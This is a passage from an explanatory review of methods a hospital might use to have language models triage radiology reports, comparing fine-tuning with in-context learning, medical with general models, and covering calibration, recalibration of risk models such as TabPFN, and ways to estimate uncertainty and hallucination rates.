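An example does harm if accuracy rises when it is removed. Checking six examples takes seven runs on the same labelled test reports, one with the full prompt and one without each example. Staff should compare the answers report by report, because *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) found that irrelevant text in a prompt can make some answers right and others wrong while leaving average accuracy almost unchanged.

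Suppose that removing one example corrects 11 of 200 answers and makes four others wrong. Accuracy rises by 3.5 points, but a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 12% of the time. With six examples to test, one such result is weak evidence. It justifies rereading the example, but not deleting it immediately. The example may be correctly labelled but unusual, or removing it may have changed the balance or order of the others.

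The method can also miss mistakes when two examples contain the same error, because removing either one leaves the other in place, and both may seem harmless. Staff should also try removing similar examples together, and include a run with no examples. That run gives the zero-shot answers that some decision rules use when the examples look unreliable.

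## Specialised and general models compared

Instead of relying on examples in a prompt, a hospital can use a model already trained for its field or task. It could fine-tune a general model on its own labelled reports, or choose a model that a developer has trained further on medical text. Neither kind of specialised model is always more reliable than a general one.

A task can also be specialised, whatever the model. Few texts written outside the hospital use its definition of "urgent", so a medical model may not have learned that definition, even if it has learned far more about haemorrhages than a general model.

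In Bayesian terms, narrow training concentrates the prior on tasks within a field, which leaves less probability for everything else. In the earlier example, one report on an emergency patient without bleeding, labelled "not urgent", raised the probability of the bleeding rule from 50% to 90%. Suppose a specialised model was trained almost entirely on reports from hospitals that use the emergency rule, so its prior for the bleeding rule is one in a thousand. Each such example multiplies the odds of the bleeding rule by nine, so the rule's probability is only 42% after three examples and 87% after four. At a hospital that does use the emergency rule, the same model would need no examples.

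### Fine-tuning against in-context learning

Some early studies suggested that in-context learning handles unfamiliar cases better than fine-tuning, but one of them compared GPT-3 with a fine-tuned model about 500 times smaller. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on the same models, which had 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and usually used 16 examples. In one task, the model judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the unfamiliar cases were sentence pairs designed to catch models that judge by shared words.

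Fine-tuning a model with 6.7 billion parameters worked about as well as in-context learning with a model of 30 billion. When both methods used a model of 6.7 or 13 billion parameters, fine-tuning was 8 to 12 points more accurate on unfamiliar cases, but it had no advantage at 30 billion. The paper's conclusion that fine-tuning is better even at that size seems to depend on saving several versions of each model during training and picking the one that did best on the unfamiliar cases themselves. A hospital could choose a version fairly by using a separate sample, and in one of the paper's tests 50 cases were enough to find the good versions.

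*Selective Annotation Makes Language Models Better Few-Shot Learners* (2022) found the opposite. In-context learning beat fine-tuning with as few as 18 labelled examples, and its accuracy usually levelled off at 100 or 300. The choice of examples may explain the conflict. Mosbach and colleagues drew theirs at random, whereas the 2022 study selected which examples to label, and that selection helped in-context learning but not fine-tuning.

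In-context learning has a clearer advantage when a model must reason from new facts. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, taught Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, either by fine-tuning or by putting them in the prompt. In one dataset, the training sentences gave a fictional celebrity's name followed by a description, and the test asked for the name given the description. The fine-tuned model got almost none right, while the model with the sentences in its prompt got nearly all of them right. In-context learning was also better at drawing conclusions from two statements combined. The researchers largely closed the gap by adding reversals and conclusions, which a model had written from the facts, to the fine-tuning data.

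A hospital protocol is more like these facts than like a set of labelled reports. If the hospital fine-tunes a model on the protocol, it should add rephrased and worked-out versions of each rule. Or it could keep the protocol in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues tested only one model, mostly with nonsense words, so the size of the gap may differ for other models or ordinary words.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, invented languages, each with its own grammar for strings of symbols, so that models could not rely on prior knowledge. They tested whether 18 models with up to 13 billion parameters gave correct strings a higher probability than strings made incorrect by a single edit. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

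After fine-tuning on about 512 examples, every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, scores ranged from below 0.6 for Llama-3.1-8B to above 0.75 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Fine-tuning also gave higher scores for most models when both methods used the same number of examples. When the grammar changed between training and testing, however, the two methods did about equally well, and both worked only for the smallest change.

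In-context learning also performed worst when the strings used tokens that were rare in the model's training data, even though the grammar was the same. Abbreviations that are rare outside one hospital could cause similar problems, although nobody has tested this.

### A test on radiology reports

In *Data-Efficient Language Model for Assessing Pulmonary Embolism Diagnostic Certainty From Radiology Reports*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on a task similar to the hospital's. Three radiologists labelled 173 scan reports as definitely negative, probable or definitely positive for pulmonary embolism, a blockage of a lung artery, usually by a blood clot. The team used 138 reports for training and 35 for testing. The test set had 23 definitely negative reports and six in each of the other categories.

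The study scores models by macro F1, as the news experiment did. The formula for each category is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

BioBERT, a fine-tuned model, probably labelled all 35 test reports "definitely negative", because its scores are exactly what that would produce. Precision for that category would be 23/35, or 0.66, and recall would be 1, giving an F1 of 0.79. F1 for the other two categories would be zero, so the average F1 would be 0.26, even though 66% of the answers would be right.

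The table gives the average F1 for three methods. PECertainty is the team's own model. It has only 355 million parameters, and the team fine-tuned it to distinguish between reports with different labels.

| Examples per category | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | All training reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, in-context learning | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | – | – | – | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
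| PECertainty | – | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

In-context learning was well ahead of fine-tuned GPT-3.5 at five examples per category, but behind it at seven and ten. At ten, both methods got 27 of the 35 reports right, so they differed only in how the eight mistakes each made were distributed across the categories. The 95% intervals, 0.47 to 0.83 for in-context learning and 0.58 to 0.88 for fine-tuning, mostly overlap. With only six test reports in each of the rarer categories, one report changes a category's recall by 17 percentage points.

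Liu and colleagues suggest that in-context learning got worse after five examples because the extra ones were less similar to the query and distracted the model. But all three methods scored lower at ten examples than at seven (PECertainty only slightly), and fine-tuned models don't have a longer prompt to distract them. An unlucky draw of extra reports, or chance in such a small test, could explain the decline just as well. The study is good evidence that a few examples help GPT-3.5 with this task, but weak evidence that five is the best number or that fine-tuning is better at ten.

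PECertainty shows the risk of relying on a specialised model's score from its own hospital. On 420 reports from another medical centre, it found only half of the 64 uncertain ones. That centre also used a different labelling guideline, so the unfamiliar reports may not be the only cause. One of the model's rare errors was to label a clearly positive report "definitely negative", which is the most dangerous mistake in this task.

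### Models adapted to medicine

The kind of medical text a model is trained on may affect its performance. ClinicalBERT, a model similar to BioBERT, scored 0.87 in the same study. It had trained on hospital notes, including radiology reports, while BioBERT had trained on research articles. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to this difference, although a failed training run could also explain BioBERT's low score.

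*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) compared ten medical language models with the general models they were adapted from. Each model used the prompt format and examples that worked best for it in a search of up to 110 combinations. Across 30 comparisons on clinical notes, with three examples per prompt, the medical model was significantly better in eight, significantly worse in 17 and tied in five.

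Some of the losses were probably formatting failures. On medical exam questions with three examples, the medical models lost 38% of comparisons. When they could output only the answer letters, they lost 15%, but their share of wins stayed at 11% to 12%. After fine-tuning on the exam questions, the medical models were on average 1.6 points more accurate than the general ones, but they still had no overall advantage on clinical notes.

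More recent medical models look better. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks. The table shows win rates on the benchmarks with checkable answers. A win rate is a weighted measure of how often a model beats the others.

| General model | Medical model | Win rate, general → medical |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | 0.321 → 0.378 |
| Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B | 0.461 → 0.502 |
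| Ling Flash 2.0 | AntAngelMed | 0.517 → 0.552 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Baichuan-M2 | 0.500 → 0.552 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | Baichuan-M3 | 0.603 → 0.598 |

Two of the gains are doubtful. In another table in the paper, AntAngelMed is only 0.002 ahead of Ling Flash. Baichuan-M2's lead over Qwen2.5 may not come from medical training, because only Baichuan-M2 reasons before answering. A newer general model of about the same size, Qwen3 30B, scored 0.559. The best general models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.1, scored 0.663 and 0.640, well above every medical model in the test.

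The newer medical models may be better, but the methods also differed. Unlike Jeong and colleagues, Warner and colleagues did not search for the best prompt for each model, and they accepted correct answers in an unexpected format, which they found were more common among small and medically tuned models. Hospital software that needs an exact label would reject those answers.

Medical training seems to help small models most. In *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026), MedGemma 4B was 6.8 points more accurate than Gemma 3 4B on 1,273 exam questions when both received identical prompts. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) found that MedGemma 4B beat Gemma in most specialties, while the 27-billion-parameter version had no advantage in radiology, neurology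 or nephrology. Choosing a better general model can help as much as medical training. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), medical training improved two models by about 17% and 20% relative to their general versions, but an unadapted Qwen3-8B had the highest average score.

The benefit also depends on what is in the prompt. In *MedMeta* (2026), models wrote conclusions for reviews of medical research. MedGemma did better than Gemma when both relied on what they had learned in training, but not significantly better when the prompt included source material. Buskila found that adding retrieved passages did not significantly help either model, but those passages were explanations of other exam questions, so they may often have lacked the fact needed. A hospital's prompt contains the report itself and perhaps the protocol, so it is more like the *MedMeta* test with sources.

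Specialisation can also make a model worse in its own field. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a medically tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B understood medical jargon less well than the general version and was more overconfident about it. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026), further training on German medical text greatly improved 7-billion-parameter models' scores on German medical tests, but the adapted models sometimes mixed languages or wrote too much.

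### Whether fine-tuning weakens learning from examples

A hospital might fine-tune a model on last year's reports and later add examples of a new policy to the prompt. This works only if the model can still learn from examples in the prompt. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) shows why a fine-tuned model may lose this ability.

One analysis uses a simplified transformer with one layer of attention on linear tasks. The model's query-key matrix controls how it compares the query with the examples, and its value matrix controls what information it passes on from them. If fine-tuning uses only prompts without examples, the comparison is useless, and the best solution for the training task zeroes the weights that perform the comparison. The model then stores the task in its value matrix and can no longer use examples properly.

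The table applies their formulas to a task with five weights, a signal of 1 and noise of 0.1. The lowest possible error is 0.1, and always answering zero gives an error of 1.1. The opposite task reverses the signs of the weights. The last two columns assume unlimited examples.

| Training | Same task, no examples | Same task, with examples | Opposite task, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| General training only | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
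| Fine-tune all weights | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Fine-tune the value matrix only | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Fine-tune the value matrix, partly on prompts with examples | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Fine-tuning all the weights makes the model perform the new task perfectly when the prompt contains no examples, but it fails when examples are included, even on that same task. Fine-tuning only the value matrix reduces accuracy somewhat when there are no examples, but preserves nearly all of the model's ability to learn from them.

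Real models don't fail this completely, but Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-3B. Fine-tuning on humanities questions made the model more accurate when the prompt had no examples, but less accurate when it had seven. Fine-tuning only the value matrices avoided this loss. Including prompts with examples in the fine-tuning helped further on humanities questions, but made the model less accurate on science questions when the prompt had examples.

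The examples used during such training also matter. *Contrast Matters* (2026) tested four language models on translation and on converting questions into database queries or other formal code. Models trained with randomly chosen examples gained little from closely related ones later. Models trained with similar examples tended to copy answers from the prompt and did worse on cases with no close match. Mixing similar and dissimilar examples avoided both problems.

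Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at following instructions. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on new knowledge lowered scores on an instruction-following test by about 8 to 15 points, while scores on several tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed. A fine-tuned model might therefore know the hospital's field well and still ignore a new rule in its prompt. Before relying on prompt changes, staff should reverse a rule in the prompt, add a few examples that follow the reversed rule, and check that the answers change.

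### Choosing between them

If a hospital has up to about 20 labelled reports, a general model with a protocol and examples in its prompt is the better-supported choice. Mosbach and colleagues found that fine-tuning can work with 16 examples, but the hospital would have no reports left to choose among the fine-tuned versions or test the result.

The evidence conflicts for training sets of about 20 to a few hundred reports. Liu and colleagues found no real difference with 138 training reports, while Mosbach and colleagues found that their larger fine-tuned models kept improving up to 128 examples. The hospital therefore has to try both methods on the same test reports.

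With several hundred reports or more, the evidence favours fine-tuning over in-context learning, provided that future cases resemble the training cases. This evidence includes the results on invented languages and the drug-interaction test of Dil and colleagues, in which a small fine-tuned model did far better than in-context learning. These boundaries are rough because they come from different tasks and mostly from older or smaller models.

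If the policy changes every few months, in-context learning has an advantage at any of these sizes. Staff can replace the protocol and examples in a day, then retest. Fine-tuning again would also require enough reports labelled under the new policy. A medically adapted model is worth trying when the hospital must run a small model on its own computers, but the hospital should compare it with the newest general model of the same size.

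The more harm an error could do, the more evidence the hospital needs before it acts on either kind of model. For tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as sorting old reports for a teaching collection, a general model with a few examples may be good enough, and fine-tuning would be hard to justify. An average F1 from 35 reports is not enough evidence to choose either model when a mistake could leave a haemorrhage untreated. The hospital should compare the models' miss rates on a large set of its own urgent reports, and radiologists should keep reading every report until those rates are known.

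## Whether the model's stated probabilities match its error rate

A miss rate describes a whole set of reports. For a single report, the hospital has only the model's stated confidence, such as 83%. Staff would like to accept the confident answers and send the doubtful ones to a radiologist, but a confidence of 83% helps them only if about 83% of the answers given with that confidence are right.

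### Measuring calibration on ten reports

Suppose a model labels ten reports and a radiologist then checks the labels:

| Confidence | 55% | 60% | 65% | 70% | 75% | 85% | 90% | 93% | 95% | 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right? | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

The most common measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

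$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of answers, |B_m| is the number in bin *m*, and acc and conf are that bin's accuracy and average confidence. With one bin below 80% and one above, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The five answers below 80% have an average confidence of 65%. Four of them are right, so accuracy is 80% and the gap is 15 points.
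2. The five answers above 80% have an average confidence of 92%. Four are right again, so the gap is 12 points.
3. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 12 = 13.5 points.

With a single bin, the same ten answers give an ECE of only 1.5 points, because the model's underconfidence below 80% cancels its overconfidence above that. With one bin per answer, the ECE is 31.5 points. If the 95% answer had been wrong, the two-bin ECE would have been 23.5 points instead of 13.5.

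Small samples also make the ECE too high on average. If a perfectly calibrated model is 90% confident in every answer, its accuracy in a bin of five answers can be 80% or 100% but never 90%, and the gap between accuracy and confidence averages 12 points. The average gap is still 5 points with 20 answers in the bin and about 2.4 with 100. A hospital that spreads 200 reports over ten bins could easily measure an ECE of 5 points for a perfectly calibrated model.

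The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It needs no bins, and lower is better. The ten answers score 0.168. A model with the same labels and a flat confidence of 80% would score 0.160, so varying the confidence made the score worse here. But the Brier score also falls when a model gets more answers right, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

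### What more examples do to calibration

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, measured both accuracy and ECE as they added examples to the prompts of LLaMA, a family of language models from that year. These are some of the results for the version with 30 billion parameters, as accuracy / ECE:

| Task | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
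| Film reviews | 61% / 8 | 93% / 16 | 94% / 14 | 96% / 11 | 96% / 8 |
| News topics | 37% / 26 | 83% / 4 | 82% / 5 | 82% / 5 | 86% / 5 |
| Commonsense questions | 36% / 5 | 59% / 23 | 61% / 29 | 64% / 28 | 65% / 29 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding examples first makes calibration worse and then better. This was true for film reviews, but on news topics the first example greatly improved calibration, and on commonsense questions the ECE never came back down. The low ECE without examples on that last task has little value, since the model was right only about a third of the time and its confidence was about as low.

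Two of their other findings matter more to a hospital. With more examples or larger models, a larger share of the wrong answers came with high confidence, which makes them harder to catch. Versions of LLaMA fine-tuned for chat were more accurate but less well calibrated than the originals.

Newer models show a similar pattern. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) found that accuracy usually rose with more examples, while calibration improved only mildly. On one task, deciding when to use a software tool, calibration got worse although accuracy was stable. Calibration also varied widely between models. On medical exam questions with randomly chosen examples, the ECE was 6 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 29 for a small Gemma 4 model.

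The team's remedy also uses the examples as a small test set. Before the model is given each example's label, it assigns a probability to every possible label, so software can compare its confidence on the examples with its accuracy. A simple version fits a *temperature*, one number that makes all the probabilities more or less extreme. Dhar and colleagues also trained Calibformer, a network with 0.61 million parameters, to estimate from the model's record on the examples whether its answer to the query is right. They trained it on ten tasks and three language models, then tested it on other tasks and models. The table gives the average ECE, in points, with randomly chosen examples.

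| Model | Uncorrected | Fitted temperature | Calibformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 25.7 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 20.9 | 7.6 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.2 | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.2 | 7.3 | 4.9 |

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues found that temperature scaling did little to improve calibration in in-context learning. This may not conflict with the results for Phi-4-mini and Gemma. Zhang and colleagues tested recalibration on a model without chat training, whose ECE was already about 10 points on most tasks. A single temperature mainly corrects general overconfidence, which Phi-4-mini and Gemma show.

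The hospital should be careful with recalibration if it picks its examples by hand. If half the examples are urgent but only 13% of incoming reports are, the model's accuracy on the examples may differ from its accuracy on the reports. Recalibration also doesn't change the model's labels. In one set of tests, it cut the average ECE from 18.1 points to 5.4, but the Brier score fell only from 0.432 to 0.381.

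### Confidence stated in words

Many commercial models don't give users access to their probabilities, so users ask the model to state how sure it is. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions with four options each, and had them state a probability with every answer. Guessing at random and stating 25% each time would give a Brier score of 0.1875.

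Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, which leaves few useful places to set a confidence threshold.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated. That is a weak argument, since its score equals the winner's to three decimal places. The five models below the guessing baseline are much better evidence that a fairly accurate model can be badly overconfident. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models were not always better than older ones.

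Adding examples to the prompt doesn't reliably make a model's stated confidence more accurate. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), three examples slightly improved the Brier scores of all three models on school mathematics problems. On general-knowledge questions, all three scores got worse, with Qwen3-8B's rising from 0.246 to 0.272.

A model's internal activity may also contain a better estimate of its accuracy than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models encode a well-calibrated estimate of their own accuracy along one direction in their internal activity, and their stated confidence along another, almost at right angles to the first. Adjusting the internal activity to align the two reduced the calibration error, but this requires access to the model's weights. A hospital that can get the label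 probabilities should test those as well as the stated confidence.

### In-context models for tables

Hospitals also predict risks from tables of age, blood pressure and test results. TabPFN, which takes labelled table rows as its examples, suits this kind of task. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) says the first version learned from synthetic tables to approximate Bayesian inference in a single pass, but could handle only 1,000 rows of clean numbers. TabPFN-3.5, released in September 2026, has 220 million parameters and accepts up to 6,000 columns. Prior Labs describes the model's predicted distributions as calibrated and reports first place on a benchmark that scores such distributions for numerical outcomes. But a ranking doesn't show whether 20% of the patients given a 20% risk of death die.

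Real data cannot fully settle that either, because we can observe whether a patient with a 20% risk dies, but not the risk itself. In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) therefore simulated patients whose true risks he had set. He registered the protocol, including the rules for calling one method better than another, on 8 October 2026, before the main run.

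The study compared TabPFN-3.5 and two similar models, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2, against Firth logistic regression with intercept correction (FLIC). Ordinary logistic regression turns a weighted sum of a patient's measurements into a probability, but its weights become too extreme when few patients have the event. FLIC adds a penalty on extreme weights, then adjusts the predicted risks so that their average equals the observed event rate.

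The 48 core scenarios combined four relationships between measurements and risk, event rates of 3%, 10% and 30%, and samples of 200, 500, 1,000 and 3,000 patients. Ten more scenarios added difficulties such as irrelevant columns. The main measure was the average distance between a predicted risk and the true risk of patients with that prediction. Ebrahim called two methods equivalent if the 95% interval for their difference lay within one percentage point, or within 0.3 points at the 3% event rate. Each model's record against FLIC in the core scenarios was:

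| Model | Equivalent | Better | Worse | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 44 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| TabICLv2 | 40 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Mitra-v2 | 44 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Every "better" rating came from samples of 200 patients with a 3% event rate, or only about six events each. "Equivalent" is a generous label, though, because in 12 of the 48 scenarios even a perfect model that predicted the true risks was rated only equivalent to FLIC.

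The fixed scenarios may also understate what the table models can do. Ebrahim drew another 1,000 designs at random, with 4 to 30 measurements and 150 to 4,000 patients, and fitted a statistical model to the results. This fitted model estimated that the table models beat FLIC by more than one point in 25% to 38% of designs, mostly those with small samples and many measurements, and never lost by that much. However, its predictions agreed with only 12 to 15 of the 48 core scenarios, perhaps partly because those scenarios all had eight measurements. A hospital with 200 patients and 25 measurements has some reason to try TabPFN, although the study's title is fair for larger samples.

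### Why 3,000 patients were often too few

Matching FLIC is a modest achievement if FLIC is unreliable. Ebrahim also counted how often a sample produced a "weakly calibrated" model, meaning its predictions were right about the average risk and neither too extreme nor too cautious, within set tolerances. The target was 80% of samples. The table gives the ranges across the four kinds of relationship, with 3,000 patients.

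| Event rate | FLIC, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 75–83% | 29–39% |
| 10% | 63–78% | 8–13% |
| 3% | 35–50% | 1–3% |

Rare events make the problem worse because the number of events matters as well as the number of patients. At a 3% event rate, a sample of 3,000 patients includes about 90 events, with a standard deviation of about nine. FLIC matches its average predicted risk to the rate observed in the sample. By a rough calculation, chance variation in that rate is enough to put the average outside the tolerance of 0.3 percentage points in about a third of samples, and a better algorithm cannot remove this error.

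Standard sample-size rules would have required only 323 to 1,845 patients in these scenarios. The rules are designed to give a calibration slope of about 0.9 on average. The slope is 1 when predicted risks are spread out correctly and lower when they are too extreme. Because 0.9 is already at the edge of the range the study accepts, a sample that satisfies the rules can easily produce a model that falls outside that range.

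TabICLv2's poor results seem to come largely from its default temperature of 0.9, which makes predicted risks more extreme and turns a 3% risk into about 2%. At a 10% event rate with 3,000 patients, changing the temperature to 1.0 raised the share of samples that met the standard for weak calibration from 8–13% to 62–71%. A hospital should record settings like this one and repeat its calibration test whenever an update changes them.

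### Recalibrating on local patients

Logistic recalibration corrects a model's risks with two numbers, *a* and *b*, fitted to local patients:

new log-odds = *a* + *b* × old log-odds

The log-odds of a probability *p* are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The number *a* raises or lowers all the risks, while *b* makes them more or less extreme.

Whether recalibration helps depends on how inaccurate the model's probabilities are and how many local patients there are. For FLIC models built on 200 patients with a 3% event rate, recalibrating on 500 local patients cut the average error from 1.9 points to 0.8 in the simplest scenario. With only 100 local patients, recalibration made the error larger. For TabPFN-3.5 with 500 patients in its prompt and a 10% event rate, the error rose from 1.5 points to 3.5. Only about ten of those 100 local patients have the event, which is too few to estimate the correction's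 two numbers well.

Correcting FLIC, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 with data from even 500 local patients raised their error by 0.4 to 1.1 points when they already had data from 3,000 patients in the same population, because the correction replaced a good estimate with a noisier one.

Recalibration is most useful when the population changes. Ebrahim tested this on data from real patients, in an analysis he calls exploratory because he had to depart from the protocol. In a stroke trial, 80% of patients in the development group died or were left dependent on others, compared with 55% in the other countries. Without recalibration, no method's probabilities stayed accurate after this change. Recalibrating on 500 local patients cut the error from 20–22 points to about 2. In this trial, recalibrating on 100 patients also helped, but less.

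A hospital that moves a model to a new department should therefore plan to collect about 500 labelled local cases. If the model stays within the same population and was built on thousands of patients, the hospital should probably leave its probabilities unchanged. The same two-number correction can adjust a language model's probability of "urgent", but the sample sizes that work for tabular data may not work for language models.

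Passing a statistical test after recalibration is not enough to show that the recalibration worked. Ebrahim tried a rule that recalibrates a model when one test detects a problem, then runs a second test. The second test was right 86% to 88% of the time when it still detected a problem, but only about half of the recalibrated models that passed it were close enough to the truth.

### Signs of trouble inside TabPFN

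Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN*, looked for a warning that needs no local labels. They examined how an older version, TabPFN v2, internally represents the rows it must predict. In each of its 12 layers, they linked every row to its four nearest neighbours and tracked how groups of linked rows formed and broke up from layer to layer. Many short-lived groups mean that the model's representation of the data is not stabilising.

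In 45 tests with points arranged around a distorted circle, the number of groups had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the average gap between the model's confidence and the true probability. Both quantities rose as the task got harder, so this correlation is weak evidence about datasets of equal difficulty. Across six shapes and 180 smaller tests, the correlation was 0.51, but for one shape, a knot, more groups went with fewer wrong answers.

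The method evaluates a whole dataset and cannot identify which patient's prediction is wrong. Hu and Ghelichi also used only synthetic data. A hospital might monitor such a signal for changes over time, but it should not treat a low reading as evidence that the predictions are calibrated.

### Separating the two kinds of uncertainty

Even a calibrated 50% doesn't show whether the model lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) or the report is ambiguous (aleatoric uncertainty). If the uncertainty is mostly epistemic, the hospital should add labelled examples similar to the query or try a stronger model, and have a radiologist read the report in the meantime. If it is mostly aleatoric, staff should ask the report's author to clarify it, or tighten the written definition of "urgent". High aleatoric uncertainty on many reports can also be a sign that the examples have contradictory labels.

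Jayasekera and colleagues estimate the two parts by adding an imagined example. The model gets a reworded version of the query, fills in each possible label in turn, and then answers the original query again. Whatever uncertainty remains, on average, is an upper limit on the aleatoric part:

$$\text{aleatoric} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{u}\bigl[H(y \mid x, z, u, S)\bigr]$$

Here *H* is entropy, *S* the real examples, *x* the query, *y* its answer, *z* the imagined query and *u* its imagined label. The epistemic part is at least the total minus this limit.

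For the emergency patient without bleeding, the model starts at a 50% probability of "urgent", which is one bit of uncertainty. Adding a hypothetical similar patient labelled "not urgent" lowers the probability to 18%, and labelling that patient "urgent" raises it to 82%. Either way, 0.68 bits remain, so the aleatoric part is at most 0.68 bits and the epistemic part is at least 0.32. The exact values were 0.47 and 0.53, so the bounds hold but understate how much an example would help. For the vaguely written report, hypothetical labels don't change the probability, so the full bit remains.

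In practice, the method tries many rewordings and keeps the lowest result. It averages over shuffled orders of the examples and rejects any imagined query that, before its own label is known, already changes the original prediction too much. These steps push the model towards Bayesian behaviour but cannot guarantee it.

On artificial data, the estimates behaved as they should, with epistemic uncertainty falling as examples were added and highest far from them, and aleatoric uncertainty peaking where the two classes overlapped. The results were much weaker on real questions. Jayasekera and colleagues gave a model 15 examples from one collection of yes-or-no questions and checked whether its uncertainty was higher on questions from another. Epistemic uncertainty detected the unfamiliar questions better than total uncertainty in four of six pairings, but it did worse than chance in three of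 the six, including both in which the examples were medical.

Chung and colleagues estimate the aleatoric part of the uncertainty from the model's internal activity. They find the 20 attention heads that contribute most to the task, add those heads' outputs back into the model's processing to reinforce its current representation of the task, and measure the entropy that remains. They count the rest of the total uncertainty as epistemic.

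To test this, they flipped more and more of the example labels and checked whether the aleatoric estimate rose. For Llama-2-70B on questions about word meanings, the rank correlation between the share of flipped labels and the estimate was 0.80, compared with 0.73 for total entropy, which doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. For the 7-billion-parameter version, it was 0.17, compared with 0.18 for total entropy. They also made the queries unfamiliar, which should have left the aleatoric estimate flat. The estimate stayed nearly flat in the 70B model, with a correlation of 0.03, but in Qwen2.5-7B its correlation was 0.29, almost the same as the 0.30 for total entropy. The unfamiliar queries were only rewordings with special characters added, a much milder change than a new kind of scan.

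Neither team tested whether people who follow the division make better decisions. A hospital could test this on a small scale by taking 50 reports with high epistemic estimates and 50 with high aleatoric ones, adding correctly labelled examples similar to each, and running the model again. If accuracy doesn't improve more in the first group than in the second, the division doesn't help decide which reports to label.

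## Statistical tests of whether a model suits a task

Uncertainty estimates can mislead if the model is wrong for the task. The small model trained only on straight lines predicted narrow ranges for a curve, and dividing its uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts would not have exposed the mistake. Statisticians have long tested fitted models by generating data from them and checking whether real data look similar. Two methods from 2024 apply this idea to in-context learning. A third, also from 2024, tests an assumption behind both, and language models often fail this test.

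### The posterior hallucination rate

Jesson, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI*, define a hallucination as an answer that is improbable under the true task. Nobody knows the true task for certain, so they average over all the tasks that could have produced the examples, weighted by how probable each one is. The result is the *posterior hallucination rate* for a query:

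$$h_\epsilon(x) = \iint \mathbb{1}\{\log p(y \mid x, \theta) < Q_\epsilon(\theta, x)\}\; dP(y \mid x, S)\; dP(\theta \mid S)$$

As before, *S* is the set of examples, *x* the query, *y* an answer and *θ* a possible task. 𝟙 equals one when the condition in braces holds and zero otherwise. The threshold *Q* depends on a chosen number *ε*. With two possible labels, the less likely label counts as a hallucination if its probability under the task is below *ε*.

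For the emergency patient without bleeding, with *ε* = 0.75, "urgent" is a hallucination under the bleeding rule and "not urgent" is one under the emergency rule. A model that weighs the rules equally gives each answer half the time, so its hallucination rate is 50%. After one similar example labelled "not urgent", the bleeding rule has a probability of 90% and the model answers "urgent" 18% of the time. The hallucination rate falls to 0.9 × 18% + 0.1 × 82%, or about 24%. A second such example lowers the rate to 12%.

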